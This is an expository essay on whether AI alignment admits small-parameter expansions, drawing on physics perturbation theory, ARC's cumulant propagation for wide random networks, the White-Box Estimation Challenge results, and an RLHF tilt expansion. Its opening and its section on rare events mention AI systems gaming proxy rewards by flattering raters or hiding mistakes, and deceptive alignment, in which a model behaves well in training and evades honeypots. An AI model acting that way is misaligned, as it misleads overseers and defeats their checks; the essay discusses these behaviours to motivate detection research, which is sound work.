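# Whether alignment problems have small parameters that permit controlled approximation

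## What a small parameter does in physics

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. Nobody can write down what people want in a form that a training algorithm can use, so developers train on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in such as the ratings that people give to a chatbot's answers. They hope that a system with a high proxy reward also has a high true utility, meaning that it does what people want. Sometimes it does not, because flattering the raters or hiding a mistake from them can also raise the score. Researchers can measure the gap between proxy reward and true utility in particular cases, but they cannot yet calculate it in general.

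Physicists cannot calculate most things exactly. A theorist with an intractable problem often looks for a similar problem that has an exact solution, and for a small number, called a small parameter, that measures how far apart the two problems are. The theorist can then start from the solved problem, add corrections one at a time, and estimate how much the remaining corrections would change the answer. Whether alignment has a small parameter is an open question. Candidates include the inverse of a neural network's width (which theorists already use to describe networks with random weights), the strength of the optimization, and the gap in ability between a system and its overseers.

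### Rigour without proof

On what philosophers call the standard view, a mathematical proof is rigorous if a mathematician could routinely translate it into a formal proof, with every step following from stated axioms by stated rules. Blum, Rickles and Thébault (2026), in *That Damned Equation*, argue that physicists instead have their own norms about which derivations are legitimate. These norms are often unwritten, vary by field and decade, and serve mainly to make calculation possible. Richard Feynman's path integral, which adds up contributions from every possible history of a particle, had no proper mathematical definition when he introduced it, and mathematicians worked on one for decades afterwards. Feynman still used it to compute the Lamb shift, a small displacement of energy levels in hydrogen, and by the standards of theoretical physics that was enough.

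Physicists rely on experiment and error estimates to do the job that proof does in mathematics. Jaffe and Quinn write in *Theoretical mathematics* that theoretical work in physics can leave "contact with reality" to the laboratory. A physicist who drops a term can also usually say roughly how large it was.

AI research has relied heavily on testing. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes conceptual rigour (clear basic concepts), epistemic rigour (scientific understanding) and operational rigour (reliable performance), and argues that modern deep learning has put operational rigour first. This is a problem for alignment because tests cover only the situations that were tried, while the failures that worry alignment researchers most may happen in untried situations or in systems that nobody has built yet. A small parameter is attractive because it could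 provide an error estimate that holds in those cases too.

### Expansions and control

A pendulum shows the vocabulary at work. Its equation of motion contains sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical, and elementary methods cannot solve it. For small angles sin θ is nearly θ, and with that replacement the equation becomes easy: every swing takes the same time, T₀. For a swing that reaches a maximum angle θ₀, in radians, the true period is

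T = T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …).

This is an expansion, a sum of terms in rising powers of a small parameter, here the unitless number θ₀². The reference point is the solved case where the parameter is zero, which here is a vanishingly small swing with period T₀. The order of a term is the power of the small parameter in it, so θ₀²/16 is the first-order correction. At 10 degrees it lengthens the period by 0.19%, and the second-order correction adds about 0.0003%. At 90 degrees the two corrections are 15% and 2%, and the true lengthening is 18%. The expansion is still usable there but needs more terms.

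The approximation sin θ ≈ θ is controlled because its error can be estimated or bounded, and reduced with more work. Antoniou and Thébault (2023), in *Theories Without Models*, use the same pendulum to explain a closely related idea. They call a mathematical simplification controlled if current science has the resources to explain why its effect is negligible at the required accuracy. It is uncontrolled if those resources are missing for now, and uncontrollable if there is good reason to think they will always be missing. An uncontrolled approximation may turn out to be excellent, but nobody can tell beforehand.

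We need to know how fast the error goes to zero as the parameter does, not only that it does. *The Relation Between Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2018) complains that much of mathematical physics leaves out this rate. It argues that a limit is of little practical use without one, because a user has one particular value of the parameter and wants the error at that value. On this view, the standard definition of an asymptotic expansion leaves open "how small is small".

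### The quartic integral

One example is simple enough to check by hand and already contains most of what can go wrong. Take

Z(g) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−x²/2 − g x⁴) dx,

with x running over all real numbers and g zero or positive. At g = 0 the integrand is the ordinary bell curve, and the factor in front makes Z(0) exactly 1. Physicists treat this integral as a miniature quantum field theory, in which the x² term stands for particles that ignore one another and the x⁴ term for their interaction. So g is the small parameter and the bell curve is the reference point.

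To expand, write exp(−g x⁴) as 1 − g x⁴ + g² x⁸/2 − g³ x¹²/6 + … and average each power of x over the bell curve. The averages of x⁴, x⁸ and x¹² are 3, 105 and 10,395. Therefore

Z(g) = 1 − 3g + 52.5g² − 1732.5g³ + 84,459g⁴ − …

The coefficients grow alarmingly, but at g = 0.01 the powers of g shrink faster, at least to begin with. Numerical integration gives the true value, 0.97405, and so the error at every order:

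| Order | Term | Running total | Error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02595 |
| 1 | −0.03000 | 0.97000 | −0.00405 |
| 2 | +0.00525 | 0.97525 | 0.00120 |
| 3 | −0.00173 | 0.97352 | −0.00053 |
| 4 | +0.00084 | 0.97436 | 0.00031 |
| 5 | −0.00055 | 0.97382 | −0.00023 |
| 6 | +0.00044 | 0.97426 | 0.00021 |
| 7 | −0.00042 | 0.97383 | −0.00022 |
| 8 | +0.00048 | 0.97431 | 0.00026 |
| 9 | −0.00061 | 0.97370 | −0.00035 |

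The terms shrink until the seventh order, where the term is about 0.0004, and then grow. By the twentieth order the term is about 3.3, more than three times the whole answer. Stopping after the sixth order gives the best total, with an error of two parts in ten thousand, and adding more terms does not improve on it.

At g = 0.1, adding corrections doesn't improve the estimate at all. The true value is 0.858, so the bare reference point, 1, is off by 0.142. The first-order term, −0.3, lowers the estimate to 0.7, which is off by 0.158. The second-order term, +0.525, is already larger in magnitude than the first.

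The reason is that higher orders depend on rarer values of x, further into the tail of the bell curve. The term of order n depends on the average of x to the power 4n, and most of that average comes from values of x near 2√n in size. However small g is, g x⁴ eventually stops being small at these values, and a polynomial in g x⁴ then approximates the exponential poorly. The ratio of one term to the previous one is roughly 16ng, which passes 1 once n exceeds 1/(16g), so a smaller g delays the point where the terms start to grow but does not remove it.

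A series that behaves in this way is called asymptotic. Mariño (2012), in *Lectures on non-perturbative effects in large N gauge theories*, gives the usual definition: if one stops at any fixed order and lets the parameter go to zero, the remainder becomes much smaller than the last term kept. In a convergent series, by contrast, the error vanishes as one keeps adding terms at a fixed value of the parameter. An asymptotic series can be useful even if it does not converge. Mariño's rule of thumb is to stop around the smallest term, which leaves an error of order exp(−A/g), where the constant A comes from the growth of the coefficients. For the quartic integral, A is 1/16, so at g = 0.001 the unavoidable error would be smaller than one part in 10²⁶.

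Further work can therefore reduce the error only to a minimum that depends on g. Above that minimum, control over the quartic integral is complete. *A Resurgent Analytic Framework for Indicial Umbral Calculus* (2026) proves that for positive g the error never exceeds the first omitted term, which readers can check against the table. The bound also holds at g = 0.1, but there it guarantees only that the first-order result's error is below 0.525, which is too loose to be much help.

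A divergent series can still give a good approximation. In *Introductory Lectures on Resurgence*, Dunne (2025) describes how George Airy derived an integral in the 1830s for the brightness of the faint extra bands inside a rainbow, but could not evaluate it beyond the second band. George Stokes later found an expansion of the integral that diverges, because its coefficients grow factorially, yet its leading term alone matched band after band. Dunne invites readers to compare that one term with ten terms of the ordinary Taylor series, which converges everywhere.

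### Dyson's argument

The most celebrated expansion in physics, that of quantum electrodynamics (QED), is probably of the same kind. QED is the theory of light and electrically charged particles, and its small parameter is the fine-structure constant α, about 1/137. QED predicts the electron's anomalous magnetic moment, the small amount by which the electron's magnetism exceeds the value in Paul Dirac's earlier theory. *Lepton anomalous magnetic moments* (Wittig, 2025) sets out the calculation order by order in α/π. The first order contributes 0.00116141. The second subtracts about 0.0000018, and each of the next three is smaller than the one before by a factor of more than a hundred. The total through fifth order is 0.00115965217848. The measured value is 0.00115965218059, a difference of two parts in a billion. The strong and weak nuclear forces also make small contributions.

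The fifth-order calculation required evaluating 12,672 Feynman diagrams, each a shorthand for an integral. Two groups at first disagreed by five standard deviations about one set of them. A diagram-by-diagram comparison traced the discrepancy to 98 integrals that one group had sampled at too few points, and the corrected results agree. Errors in a controlled expansion can usually be traced to specific terms in this way.

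Dyson (1952), in *Divergence of Perturbation Theory in Quantum Electrodynamics*, nevertheless argued that the series cannot converge. If a power series for a physical quantity in e², the square of the electron's charge, converged at some positive value of e², it would also converge at every value closer to zero, including negative ones. It would then give smoothly varying answers for slightly negative e². But if e² were negative, like charges would attract, and empty space would be unstable. Enough electron-positron pairs, with the electrons gathered in one region and the positrons in another, would have less energy than the vacuum, so quantum tunnelling would eventually produce them, followed by more and more. Since no well-behaved answer exists for negative e², the series cannot converge for any positive e² either.

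The same argument applies to the quartic integral, where it is purely mathematical. If g is even slightly negative, exp(−g x⁴) grows without limit at large x and the integral is infinite. Its series in g therefore converges only at g = 0.

Dyson called the argument "lacking in mathematical rigor and in physical precision". He estimated that the smallest term comes at roughly order 137, far beyond any calculation anyone contemplates, and concluded that the divergence does not affect practical work. Later results mostly support him. Huet, Rausch de Traubenberg and Schubert (2017), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the QED perturbation series*, describe a proof of divergence that C. A. Hurst gave for a simpler theory soon after Dyson's argument. It combines a lower bound on each diagram, a count of diagrams that grows factorially, and the fact that all the diagrams have the same sign. In QED the signs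 differ and the diagrams cancel extensively, so the proof does not apply there. Huet and colleagues consider it safe to rule out convergence of the full series, but add that physicists still know little about how its coefficients behave at high order.

Antoniou and Thébault say that QED is not a controlled approximation. Infinitely many functions can share one asymptotic series, and mathematicians usually single out the right one by Borel summation, which divides the series' nth coefficient by n! and later restores the missing factor with an integral. This method recovers the quartic integral exactly, but nobody expects it to work for QED. So no theorem establishes that the first five terms lie close to the theory's true prediction, or even that the theory has a unique prediction. Their argument seems logically right, but it leaves out how much evidence physicists have in practice: the computed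 terms fall steeply, and their sum agrees with an extremely precise measurement. QED is controlled in the sense that physicists can estimate its error and the measurement supports their estimate, though they have not bounded the error. A theory of alignment that met the same standard would be a major advance, but it would need its own substitute for the measurement.

### Other ways an expansion fails

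Divergence like that of the QED series is a mild failure because the early terms are still accurate. Other failures are worse, and some make even the first term inaccurate.

In a singular perturbation, the solved case differs in kind from its neighbours. The equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has one solution at ε = 0, x = 1, but two at ε = 0.01, about 0.99 and about −101. An expansion around the ε = 0 solution approximates the first more closely at each order but never produces the second, which recedes to infinity as ε shrinks. Fluids behave similarly. A fluid with no viscosity slips freely past a wing, while air, which has very little, sticks to the surface and forms a thin layer that governs the drag. Setting the viscosity to zero therefore removes the drag an engineer wants to calculate, even though the viscosity really is small.

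Some effects are beyond all orders, meaning that no term in a power series captures them. The function exp(−1/g) is positive for every positive g, but it approaches zero so quickly as g shrinks that every coefficient of its expansion in powers of g is zero. Adding any multiple of it to a function therefore leaves that function's series unchanged. The omission hardly matters at g = 0.02, where exp(−1/g) is about 2 × 10⁻²², but exp(−1/g) rises to about 0.00005 at g = 0.1 and 0.14 at g = 0.5.

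Such terms occur in nature. A strong electric field can pull electron-positron pairs out of empty space, and Huet and colleagues give the leading rate in a weak field as proportional to exp(−πm²/eE), where m is the electron's mass, e its charge and E the field strength, in suitable units. When eE is a tenth of m², the exponential is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. At eE = m², the edge of the formula's range, it is about 0.04. Expanding the rate in powers of the field gives zero at every order, which would wrongly suggest that the process does not happen.

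The missing exponential can sometimes be recovered from the series. For this process, Huet and colleagues show that the growth of the coefficients at high order matches the exponential exactly. Resurgence, the field of mathematics covered in Dunne's lectures, uses such links systematically. But recovering the exponential this way requires many coefficients, or a formula for all of them. Most applied problems can supply only the first two or three, which contain no hint of it.

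A phase transition is an abrupt change of behaviour at a threshold, as when water freezes. In the simplest model of a magnet, the magnetization m satisfies m = tanh(km), where k is the strength of the interaction between neighbouring atoms divided by the temperature. For k up to 1, the only solution is m = 0. Past 1 the material magnetizes spontaneously, and at k = 1.1 the magnetization is already half its maximum. An expansion in k around k = 0 gives m = 0 at every order. This result is correct up to the threshold, and careful measurements at k = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would all confirm it, but it is useless past the threshold. Mariño remarks that ordinary phase transitions are related to the hidden exponentials, whose contributions can be negligible in one region and dominant in another.

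### Five tests for a candidate

These examples suggest what to ask of any quantity that someone proposes as a small parameter for alignment.

1. **The reference point is solved and safe.** Physics needs only the first half. In alignment, a limit in which the mathematics becomes easy may describe a system that is harmful, or one that does nothing of interest, and corrections to it then start from the wrong place. The reference point must also resemble its neighbours, or the perturbation is singular.

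2. **The parameter can be measured.** An expansion in an unknown number predicts nothing. Even QED feels this. Gabrielse and Venanzoni (2025), in *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments*, report that the two best determinations of α disagree by more than five standard deviations, and that this disagreement, more than any difficulty in the theory, now limits the test of the electron's magnetism.

3. **The remainder can be bounded.** A run of shrinking terms is encouraging, but it is no bound, since a term like exp(−1/g) can hide behind it. The quartic integral passes this test in full. QED passes it only in the weaker sense of an estimate that experiment supports.

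4. **Useful systems lie where the parameter is small.** The quartic series is excellent at g = 0.01 and worthless at g = 0.1. Had α been closer to 1 than to 1/137, the formal theory would be the same and the fifth-order calculation would be pointless. An expansion that holds only for networks or training runs that nobody would deploy has the same defect.

5. **It stays small as systems grow more capable.** Couplings in physics change with energy. The strong force, which binds quarks into protons, is weak in very energetic collisions and strong at the lower energies of everyday matter, where Wittig notes that it largely defies expansion. Physicists who need its contribution there take it from collision data or from large computer simulations, because nothing in the problem is small. For alignment the corresponding direction is capability. A parameter that is small for today's models and grows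 with each generation would give out just as the stakes rise.

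## Network width: an expansion that works for random networks

The simplest kind of neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each containing n neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's width is n, and its depth, L, is the number of these layers. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

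Nobody can calculate exactly what a typical network of this kind does on average over its inputs. The calculation is possible if the weights are random and the width n is infinite, so 1/n is a natural candidate for a small parameter.

### The infinite-width limit

A neuron's sum has n terms. In a random network these terms are nearly independent and none dominates, so by the central limit theorem the sum is close to Gaussian. Skewness, which is zero for a Gaussian, gives a rough illustration of how close. If z is Gaussian with mean zero, ReLU(z) has a skewness of 1.64. If a neuron in the next layer adds n independent values of this kind with random weights, the skewness of its sum is typically about 6/n, which is 0.4 at width 16 and 0.025 at width 256.

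At infinite width, the departures from Gaussian statistics vanish, leaving only means and covariances, which a short recursion computes layer by layer. Training is solvable too, as Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018. In the standard version of the limit, training changes each weight so little that every hidden neuron keeps responding to the same patterns, but the many small changes add up to a different output. The trained network in effect compares a new input with the training examples, using a measure of similarity that training doesn't alter.

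The network therefore learns no new features, meaning patterns in the input that hidden neurons come to detect. This is a serious omission in the standard limit for alignment, because a system that behaves well only when it detects a test has learned a feature. Other ways of scaling the weights and learning rates keep feature learning at infinite width, but the resulting equations are much harder to solve.

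Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin described finite-width networks as the infinite-width limit plus corrections in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022). Their small parameter is L/n, the ratio of depth to width, because each layer adds a deviation of order 1/n and these add up. The first correction puts a quartic term into the distribution, much like the x⁴ term in the quartic integral. Features also begin to change during training, by an amount proportional to L/n. As L/n approaches 1, the expansion fails, and networks that differ only in their random starting weights behave very differently.

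### One network and many inputs

That theory mostly averages over weights, so it describes what a typical random network does with a given input. Physicists call this an annealed average. A developer checking whether a system is safe has one particular network and wants to know how it behaves over many inputs. An average over inputs with the weights held fixed is called a quenched average.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tackle the quenched problem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on alignment. Their networks' weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2/n, and the last layer has no activation function. Given the weights of one such network, the task is to estimate its mean output over standard Gaussian inputs.

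The annealed version of this task is trivial. Each final weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so the mean output averaged over weights is exactly zero, which doesn't help estimate the mean output of a particular network.

### Cumulant propagation

The usual way to estimate a mean output is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. Wu and colleagues instead use cumulant propagation, a method that ARC researchers introduced in 2022. It carries an approximate description of the whole distribution of activations from layer to layer, without running the network. The description consists of cumulants up to some order K. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian.

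The simplest version, K = 1, keeps the mean of every neuron and a single average variance for each layer.

1. Start from the inputs, which all have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Multiply the means by the weights to get the mean of each neuron's sum in the next layer. Multiply the average variance by the total of that neuron's squared weights to get the variance of its sum.
3. Treat each sum as Gaussian with that mean and variance, and work out its mean and variance after the ReLU, for which there is an explicit formula.
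4. Average the variances across the layer, and go back to step 2. The means after the last layer of weights are the answer.

In a wide network, for example, every sum in the first layer has mean 0 and variance close to 2, so after the ReLU each neuron has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68. In the second layer, the mean of each sum depends on the particular weights. A neuron's average output there is about 0.97 if its sum has mean 0.8 and about 0.17 if its sum has mean −0.8.

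Setting K = 2 means keeping the full covariance matrix Σ. A weight matrix W turns Σ into WΣWᵀ. At the activation function, the algorithm recalculates each variance exactly, assuming the weighted sums are Gaussian, and multiplies the covariance of neurons i and j by c_i c_j. For a ReLU, c_i is the probability that neuron i is switched on. The resulting covariance is the first term of a series in powers of the original covariance, and the algorithm drops the rest. With K = 3, the algorithm also tracks how groups of three neurons vary together, and so on for larger K.

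Dropping those terms is safe only for pairs of different neurons. Their covariance is typically about 1/√n, so its higher powers shrink quickly as the width grows. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, and neither the variance nor its powers shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the terms with repeated neurons separately. When K is odd, they also keep one extra number from the next order up. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width. An expansion in 1/n is controlled only if every omitted term contains a power of 1/n, and the obvious way of truncating this one omits terms that don't.

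### Speed and accuracy

Sampling needs about 1/ε² samples to reach a mean squared error of ε², and each sample takes about n² operations per layer, for a total of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and an error target ε² no larger than about 1/n². The error is an average over random draws of the weights.

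The case K = 2 shows where the factor of n comes from. Multiplying n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations, as many as running roughly n samples. Those samples would give a squared error of about 1/n, whereas covariance propagation gives about 1/n². Each further order divides the error by another factor of n but adds more cumulants, about n³ of them at third order. From K = 3 upwards, Wu and colleagues store the highest-order cumulants as products of smaller arrays, which makes the algorithm about n times faster without changing its answer.

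The theorem does not establish how the error depends on depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at most c_K(L/n)^K, where the constant c_K depends only on K. They derived the power of L heuristically, and the error grew roughly as L^K in their measurements at width 256. If the conjecture is right, the small parameter is L/n, the same ratio that Roberts, Yaida and Hanin used for averages over weights.

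The experiments covered ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues averaged about 17 billion samples per network to get reference values. At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was about a thousandfold with 2 hidden layers, but sampling beat the K = 4 version with 8. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and ARC's unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling.

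In narrow, deep networks, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse, just as adding terms did for the quartic integral at g = 0.1. Wu and colleagues list as an open problem whether any method of this kind can keep up with sampling as the error target goes to zero at a fixed width. If the expansion is an asymptotic series, no choice of K can reduce the error below some minimum at each width, while more samples can always reduce the error of sampling.

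### Rare events and deception

The most important result for safety is about rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether a neuron's sum exceeds 3, so the mean output was the probability of passing the test. They ran the K = 3 algorithm with about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples usually miss any event rarer than one in 5,695, and sampling estimates for such events are worse than a guess of zero. The K = 3 estimates had a relative error below 30% at probabilities around one in 570,000, and at probabilities down to roughly one in 50 million they outperformed every alternative tested.

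The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in such estimates because it worries about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal that it would act on later. Testers can look for this with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, but ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* points out that a highly intelligent system may not fall for them. An estimate from the weights does not depend on fooling the system. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* argues that good enough estimates of this kind for frontier models should reveal deceptive alignment during training, even if the model looks benign on every training input.

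They also want to train on the estimates. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on sampled inputs, so a disastrous event that never appears in the samples has no effect on the result. Cumulant propagation produces an estimate that varies smoothly with the weights, so a developer could adjust the weights to reduce the estimate instead. The risk of the event would then affect training even if the event had never occurred. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) sets out the full plan: monitor training to detect structure as it forms, use that structure to improve the estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and optimize the model against the estimate.

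The plan is based on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. As stated in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026), the principle is that any computational process that starts from a random input has a "mechanistic" estimator of its average output that performs at least as well as random sampling. A mechanistic estimator reasons from the structure of the computation instead of running it on samples. If the process contains trained parameters, Wu and colleagues add, the estimator also needs a record of how training selected them. They acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It implies that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strategies each network has learned, without having them play any games.

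The intuition is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking at random. ARC supports the principle with examples but has no general proof. It had also conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. Hilton and colleagues found estimators that do this for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model, in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, found a counterexample to this stronger conjecture. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires an estimator to match sampling.

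### What depth does

Modern networks are deep, and ARC acknowledges in its announcement that its methods "break down as the depth grows". In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better ones. Contestants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate mean activations within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations, using any method, including sampling. AIcrowd bases the prizes on a rerun after the deadline, using unseen networks. The results below come from the public leaderboards and contestants' write-ups, which predate that rerun.

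Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, so L/n was 1/8. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. Many of the leading entries replaced random inputs with carefully spaced ones. jamesrahenry (2026) reports in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* that one leading team's most advanced cumulant method still had about eight times the squared error of sampling with spaced inputs. That team also found that the error grew with depth with exponents of 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4. The conjectured exponents are 3 and 4, so the expansion seems to fail in roughly the way ARC expected.

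The contestant Keenan Pepper located the failure more precisely in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (2026). An estimator that treated every neuron's sum as Gaussian had a squared error of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ at the last layer. When Pepper gave it each neuron's true skewness and the corresponding fourth-order statistic, the error fell 500-fold. The formula for a single layer is therefore accurate when its inputs are right, but those inputs are estimates that inherit errors from every earlier layer. By the end of the network, the median skewness was 0.43 in magnitude, far above the 0.025 that the rough calculation gave for a second layer of the same width. Tracking the third-order cumulants in full would have corrected for this, but it would have used 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire computing budget.

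Pepper asked whether the trouble came from width, depth or their ratio. In a reply to keenanpepper's forum post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, jamesrahenry compared K = 2 propagation with plain sampling using equal compute. The table shows some of the results as the squared error of propagation divided by that of sampling, so values below 1 mean propagation was more accurate.

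| Depth | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

ARC's conjecture roughly predicts this pattern. One run of K = 2 propagation takes as much compute as 2n samples, and sampling with that many would give a relative squared error of 1/(2n). The conjectured error of propagation is c₂(L/n)², so the ratio of propagation's error to sampling's should be about 2c₂L²/n. Doubling the depth should then multiply the ratio by four, and the observed increase from 8 layers to 16 at width 256 is a factor of 3.4. Quadrupling the width should divide the ratio by four, and the observed decrease from width 256 to 1,024 at 16 layers is a factor of 3.1. The conjecture also implies that the depth at which sampling matches propagation's accuracy at equal compute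 grows only as the square root of the width.

A small L/n therefore makes the approximation accurate, but not necessarily better than sampling. At width 256 and depth 32, the approximation ties with sampling that uses 512 samples, so its error is about 4% of the output's standard deviation. That is reasonably accurate for an ordinary average. Rare events are the reason to want a method better than sampling, and the contest did not test them.

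For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. L/n was now 1/64, and the ranking of the methods reversed. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, a one-person team then in about tenth place, describes an estimator built on ARC's K = 3 algorithm. ARC's example of K = 2 propagation had a squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ on the contest networks. Adding the third-order cumulants reduced this to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and an approximate fourth-order correction reduced it to 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. The final version was about 200 times better than pure sampling on the contest's score, which multiplies squared error by the share of the budget used.

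504aldo's notes also explain why deeper networks take more computation. Every ReLU layer creates new non-Gaussianity, which all later layers transform and pass on. Leaving out the contribution of one earlier layer roughly quadrupled the final error. 504aldo looked for shortcuts in about 25 papers and found none. The papers on finite width average over weights, which makes the third-order cumulants cancel, and those on fixed weights don't go beyond covariances.

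### What training does

All these results are for networks with random weights. The algorithm starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order deviations from it. This works because in a wide random network each order of deviation is smaller than the one before. The Alignment Research Center notes that in a trained network, specific higher-order deviations can become much more important.

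For example, suppose that neurons a and b are independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that training has produced a third neuron, c, that computes their product. Any two of the three are uncorrelated, so a Gaussian approximation with those covariances treats all three as independent and gives a probability of 1/8 to all three being negative. This never happens, because c is positive when a and b are both negative. The relationship appears only in the third-order cumulant of a, b and c, which equals 1 at any width. For three different neurons in a random network of width n, it would be about 1/n.

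K = 3 propagation could capture the relationship in this example. But if a neuron computed the product of nine others, the same kind of relationship would first appear in the tenth-order cumulants, and a full list of those has about n¹⁰ entries. An estimator would need a way to select the few entries to track.

In a small test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using cumulant propagation to estimate the loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover only random networks, and the width-8 network stops being random as soon as training begins.

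ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would update the estimator after each small step of training by giving it "advice" about which higher-order deviations now matter. One version would describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution and expand around that distribution. ARC doubts that this version works as stated, because a network might first scramble its own weights with a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to reverse). The structure that matters would then be in the scrambled output. Nobody has yet produced the inductive step, even for small networks.

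Even if somebody did, two gaps would remain. The method needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, but developers have only examples of what users type. Wu and colleagues call this a key challenge. The method also needs a formal definition of the quantity to estimate. Cumulant propagation could at best give the expected proxy reward or the probability of a specified event. It cannot determine whether a high proxy reward means a high true utility. Predicting behaviour this way would help a great deal with alignment but would leave part of the problem unaddressed.

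### Width against the five tests

The parameter is easy to measure by counting layers and neurons. The infinite-width limit, the expansion's reference point, is also solved, but the solution doesn't help much with alignment. A random network of infinite width is harmless only because it does nothing useful. Training it in the standard limit produces a system that can fit data but learns no features, so it lacks the abilities that make advanced AI valuable and dangerous.

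For random networks of fixed depth, there is a theorem about how fast the expansion's error falls. Many successful physical theories, including QED, have no comparable result. But the theorem leaves the constants unspecified and covers only the average over random weights, so the error for a particular network could be much larger. The theorem's extension to growing depth is a conjecture, which the contest results broadly support. For trained networks, there is no bound of any kind.

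Judged by shape alone, real systems are well within the range where L/n is small. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so L/n is 1/128. It is a transformer, which is more complicated than an MLP, but its L/n is smaller than that of the Phase 2 networks. The ratio does not have to rise with capability, because developers can add width along with depth. The largest version of GPT-2, GPT-3's weaker predecessor, had a higher ratio of about 1/33, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

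L/n measures how far a random network is from Gaussian, but GPT-3's capabilities come from the ways training has made its weights non-random. Training doesn't change L/n, although the expansion may be excellent before training and useless afterwards. ARC's programme needs a number that measures how much of the learned structure the estimator's advice leaves out, and that stays small as training continues, but nobody has defined one.

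## Optimization pressure: expanding around an unoptimized system

Optimization pressure measures how strongly training selects behaviour for high proxy reward. Unlike L/n, it changes during training, and it is zero for a system that nobody has optimized yet. Developers can observe how such a system behaves, and the hope is to start from that behaviour and calculate how true utility changes as the pressure rises.

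### Tilting the base policy

The base policy is the distribution of behaviour before optimization. For a chatbot, it assigns a probability π₀(y) to each possible answer y to a prompt. A convenient way to apply optimization pressure is to multiply each probability by exp(βr(y)), where r(y) is the answer's proxy reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0, this tilted policy is the base policy. At β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to the others by about 2.7.

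The tilt is an idealized version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a chatbot on people's preferences. RLHF rewards the chatbot for answers with a high r and penalizes it for moving away from the base policy. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the density ratio (how many times more likely an answer has become). If the penalty is 1/β times the KL divergence, the tilted policy is the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

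Now let U be the true utility of an answer. Differentiating the average of U with respect to β gives the covariance of U and r under the tilted policy. Differentiating again gives a third-order cumulant, and so on. The gain in U over the base policy is therefore

β Cov(U, r) + (β²/2) κ(U, r, r) + (β³/6) κ(U, r, r, r) + …,

where every coefficient is a statistic of the base policy. The cumulant κ(U, r, r) is the average of (U − Ū)(r − r̄)², with bars for averages, and it measures how fast the covariance changes as the tilt begins. The KL divergence has a similar expansion:

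KL = (β²/2) Var(r) + (β³/3) κ(r, r, r) + ….

Since β depends on the units of reward, the small parameter is really β times the standard deviation of r. To leading order this equals √(2KL). Write ρ for the correlation between U and r, and σ_U for the standard deviation of U. To first order, the gain in true utility is then

ρ σ_U √(2KL).

For example, a correlation of 0.6 and a KL divergence of 0.02 nats give a gain of 0.12 standard deviations.

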